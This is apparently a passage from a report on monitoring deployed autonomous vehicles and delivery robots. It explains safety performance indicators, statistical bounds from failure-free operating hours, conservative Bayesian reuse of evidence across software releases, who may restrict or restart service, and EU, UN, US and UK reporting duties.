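A *safety performance indicator* is a measured quantity with a limit, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity passes the limit, the claim fails. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) explains the two kinds that UL 4600 distinguishes. *Lagging* indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions. *Leading* indicators, such as unexpected fallbacks, are meant to warn before anyone is hurt. The standard does not allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

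The example fleet could use one lagging indicator and two leading ones:

| Indicator | Monthly limit | Data source | Claim it would overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhandled hazardous misperceptions | 3 in 30,000 robot-hours | Collisions, near misses and complaints, checked against recordings | At most one per 10,000 robot-hours goes unhandled |
| Objects near the planned path that perception missed without an alarm | 1.5% of 1,140 objects | Random labelling audit | The monitor detects enough of perception's errors |
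| Fallbacks that take over two seconds from alarm to standstill | 1% of fallbacks | The robots' own logs | The robot stops in time after an alarm |

Small counts make the lagging indicator unreliable from month to month. A fleet with a true rate of one per 12,000 hours meets its target but will still exceed the limit in about 24% of months. Raising the limit to six would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but a fleet with twice the permitted rate would then stay within the limit in about 61% of months.

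The audit gives a clearer signal. Suppose that before release, perception missed 2% of objects near the path and the monitor flagged half of those misses, so 1% of objects were missed without being flagged. If nothing changes, the audit will exceed its limit about 4% of the time, compared with about 87% if unflagged misses double. The audit directly counts cases where both perception and the monitor fail, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that they fail independently. However, most of these misses will be harmless.

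The third indicator needs no labels. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² takes 1.5 seconds to stop, which leaves half a second for processing. At one false alarm per robot per day, the fleet logs about 3,000 fallbacks a month, which is enough to check whether wet leaves or slower software has lengthened the stops.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its limit, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They propose *meta-indicators*, which check the other indicators. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs even though no lower-level indicator had passed its limit. If a delivery robot hits someone while both leading indicators look normal, the operator has to investigate the indicators as well as the robot.

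A badly chosen limit can also indicate a change when nothing has changed. Denney and Pai allow the disconnection step to fail at most twice in ten runs. If the step still succeeded 75% of the time, the rate measured before release, it would exceed that limit in about 47% of ten-run sets.

### Hours without a failure

If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about

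3/n.

To show a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, the example fleet needs 300,000 hours without a failure, which takes 300 days. If the operator installs a new release every month, each release runs for only 30,000 hours, so the operator can at best show a failure rate below one per 10,000 hours for each release.

That bound equals the fleet's limit, so one month without an unhandled event would just be enough. But a fleet with a true rate of one per 12,000 has only an 8% chance of a month without one. An 80% chance requires a true rate of about one per 134,000. A single event in the month weakens the bound to one per 6,300.

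*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

The formula also holds only if the operator knows about every failure. If the operator finds a share f of them, the bound becomes 3/(f·n). A month with no detected failures then shows only that the rate is below one per 5,000 hours with half of all failures found, or below one per 1,000 hours with a tenth found.

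A month with few or no onboard alarms is weak evidence that perception is working well. Suppose the monitors normally detect half of the fleet's 30 hazardous misperceptions a month, which gives 15 true alarms. If true alarms fall to about eight, perception may have improved, or drift may have halved the monitors' detection rate. A month with no true alarms would be a reason to inspect the monitors.

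Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the records needed to judge decisions to continue or intervene. For each decision, the log should hold the software version, the conditions and enough sensor data for somebody to judge it later. If the vehicle continued, the team can usually tell from later recordings whether it was right to. If it braked, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so the team has to simulate what would have happened without braking, and its conclusion depends on that simulation.

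The log must also distinguish misses from false alarms. In Salako and Muhammad's invented example, 50,000 decisions include two misses and two false alarms. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four were misses. Salako and Muhammad find that such records can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

### Carrying evidence across releases

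Rather than discard its record at each software release and waste evidence, an operator can use *conservative Bayesian inference* to keep some of that evidence without assuming that the new software is as safe as the old. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete distribution of how probable each failure rate is, which engineers can seldom justify. In the conservative version, they make only a few weaker statements. The calculation covers every distribution consistent with those statements and gives the lowest confidence that any of those distributions would produce.

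For a single release, Zhao and colleagues start with a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε. After n hours without a failure, the lowest confidence that the rate is within a looser limit p is approximately

C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

The worst case places all the remaining doubt on a rate just above p, where an excessive rate is hardest to rule out. Suppose the example fleet's operator has improved its robots and is 90% confident, before any street driving, that they fail at most once per 100,000 hours. The operator then needs about 8,300 hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit of one failure per 10,000 hours. If it starts with only 10% confidence, it needs about 57,000 hours.

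For a new release, Zhao and colleagues add a second number, φ, for the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table applies their formula to an old release that ran 30,000 hours without a failure, with the same 90% confidence that it meets its goal.

| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Failure-free hours it needs |
|---|---|
| 99% | none |
| 95% | 5,600 |
| 90% | 13,500 |
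| 80% | 22,400 |
| 50% | 38,600 |

The judgement about φ can therefore matter more than a month of driving. The last three rows also exceed the 8,300 hours for a fresh start, despite the extra evidence. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to different starting beliefs. The fresh-start calculation assumes 90% confidence that the new release meets the goal, while the table assumes only that the new release probably compares well with the old one.

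A very long clean record on the old release can increase the hours required. With 300,000 clean hours, the figure in the 90% row rises from 13,500 hours to 42,900. Such a record is evidence that the old release was almost perfect. In the formula's worst case, the old release was almost perfect only if the new one is worse, so the record is also evidence that the new one is worse.

Engineers still have to justify φ. If two of an operator's last 20 releases introduced a hazard, a φ above 90% needs a good explanation. A high φ is plausible for a small change to a speed limit but much harder to justify for a retrained network. *Safety Case Templates* is stricter and requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version. It considers data from older versions probably unusable for learned components because nobody can explain the models well enough. Conservative inference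 requires the operator to state a number that an assessor can challenge, but it does not resolve this objection.

The same method can reuse evidence when the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car whose software stays the same from winter to summer. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the paper bases 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter on this drop. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence because it cannot remove the doubt about how the seasons compare.

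This helps only when conditions become easier. A summer of driving gives a fleet's operator no reason to believe that winter will be at least as safe. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate within each season. If lenses yellow a little every week, the oldest hours become less relevant, but the formula weights them the same as the newest. A drift test that finds nothing provides some support for φ, but it rules out only changes the test could have detected.

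### Safety cases updated from live data

Some researchers want software to revise the safety case automatically. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Each claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to one. After r successes and s failures they are

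r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2).

The detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, which gives a belief of about 0.96, although the researchers add some uncertainty about the quality of the test data. During operation, a frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten good frames produce a belief of 0.83, and seven good frames with three failures produce 0.58. The software merges the result from each group of ten frames with the earlier opinion. If the group includes failures, the software also moves some belief directly to disbelief. Confidence therefore falls at once after a failure and recovers slowly, which deliberately departs from Bayesian updating.

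The demonstration took place in a driving simulator, which gave the software the position of every cone. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which would not be true of real video. Its rule counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in cone detection. On a real vehicle without outside information, the method could not distinguish an empty road from one full of undetected cones.

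Denney and Pai built a prototype that connects live data to a safety case. It imports measurements from simulations or sensors, recalculates the indicators and shows, next to each claim or safeguard, whether the relevant conditions hold, in red or green. The prototype uses only average values in the risk calculation, so a reliability estimate based on ten runs counts as much as one based on 10,000. Neither study tested its method on a working fleet. Until somebody does, an operator could let live data lower confidence automatically but require a person to approve any increase.

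### Who may restrict or restart service

Ratiu and colleagues list increasingly severe responses, including lowering speeds, closing an area to the vehicles, and grounding the whole fleet. How quickly an operator must act depends on the fleet's size as well as the hazard. If the rate of unhandled events rises from one to two per 10,000 hours, a ten-day delay leads to an average of one extra event in the example fleet and ten in a fleet of 1,000 robots.

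Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators and safety managers follow live indicators, while regulators receive periodic summaries with a record of each decision. The example fleet also needs rules about who can act on that information. Because a mistaken restriction usually costs less than a mistaken restart, the rules could demand less evidence for the first than for the second:

| Decision | Who may take it | Evidence needed |
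|---|---|---|
| Narrow the ODD | Any duty manager | One credible report or a broken limit |
| Withdraw a release | The safety manager | A hazard that the previous release handles correctly, or an unexplained rise in errors on updated robots |
| Restart service | A safety committee independent of the operations team | A known cause, a repair tested on the recorded failures and on new ones, and fresh support for the claim that failed |

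Withdrawing a release is not always safer, because the previous release may lack a fix for a different hazard. The operator can narrow the ODD while comparing the two releases. Herd and Heinemann propose waiting until a drop in confidence has lasted a minimum period, so that the system does not switch back and forth. This delay makes sense for retraining, but a duty manager should be able to close a flooded street immediately.

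A regulator may also impose a restriction, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The operator's committee then cannot restart service on its own and needs evidence that outsiders can check.

### Reporting duties

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets three reporting deadlines for manufacturers of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must notify the authorities "without delay" of critical occurrences, which are collisions that cause an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold. They have one month to report certain other problems, including driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a safe stopped state when necessary. Once a year they must report totals per hour or kilometre and show that the vehicles' safety is consistent with the assessment made before release.

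That annual comparison comes closest to a legal test of the safety case against field data. The one-month rule also covers a newly identified, significant safety problem that leads the manufacturer to modify the system. A fault like the one with school buses would probably qualify, even without a collision. But the manufacturer can report only problems that its own monitoring or other people have found, and the rules do not set a detection rate for that monitoring. An amendment in force since March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer may have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). These duties may therefore soon apply to much larger fleets.

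The new UN rules take a similar approach but were not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July, after the vote in June. It becomes binding on those that accept it unless more than a fifth object within six months. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, UN News reports. They must also report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A Japanese official explained that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The rules therefore depend heavily on the accompanying guidance. By April 2026 its drafters had settled the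 advice on reporting templates and safety performance indicators, but GlobalAutoRegs lists examples of reportable situations and measures of driving outside the ODD as unfinished.

The United States relies more on crash reports, recalls and investigations. Waymo's vehicles drove past school buses without causing collisions, so crash reports alone would not have revealed those incidents. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the government itself to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

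Most of these duties do not apply to robots that work off the road. The EU regulation covers vehicles for passengers and goods, and the UN one adds light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Neither normally covers pavement robots, farm machines or drones, which may instead be subject to machinery law, aviation law or local permits. UL 4600 is not limited to road vehicles, but an operator has to follow it only if a law, permit or contract requires it. A city that licenses the example fleet could write the three indicators into the permit, require the operator to report each broken limit, and reserve the power to close a district.
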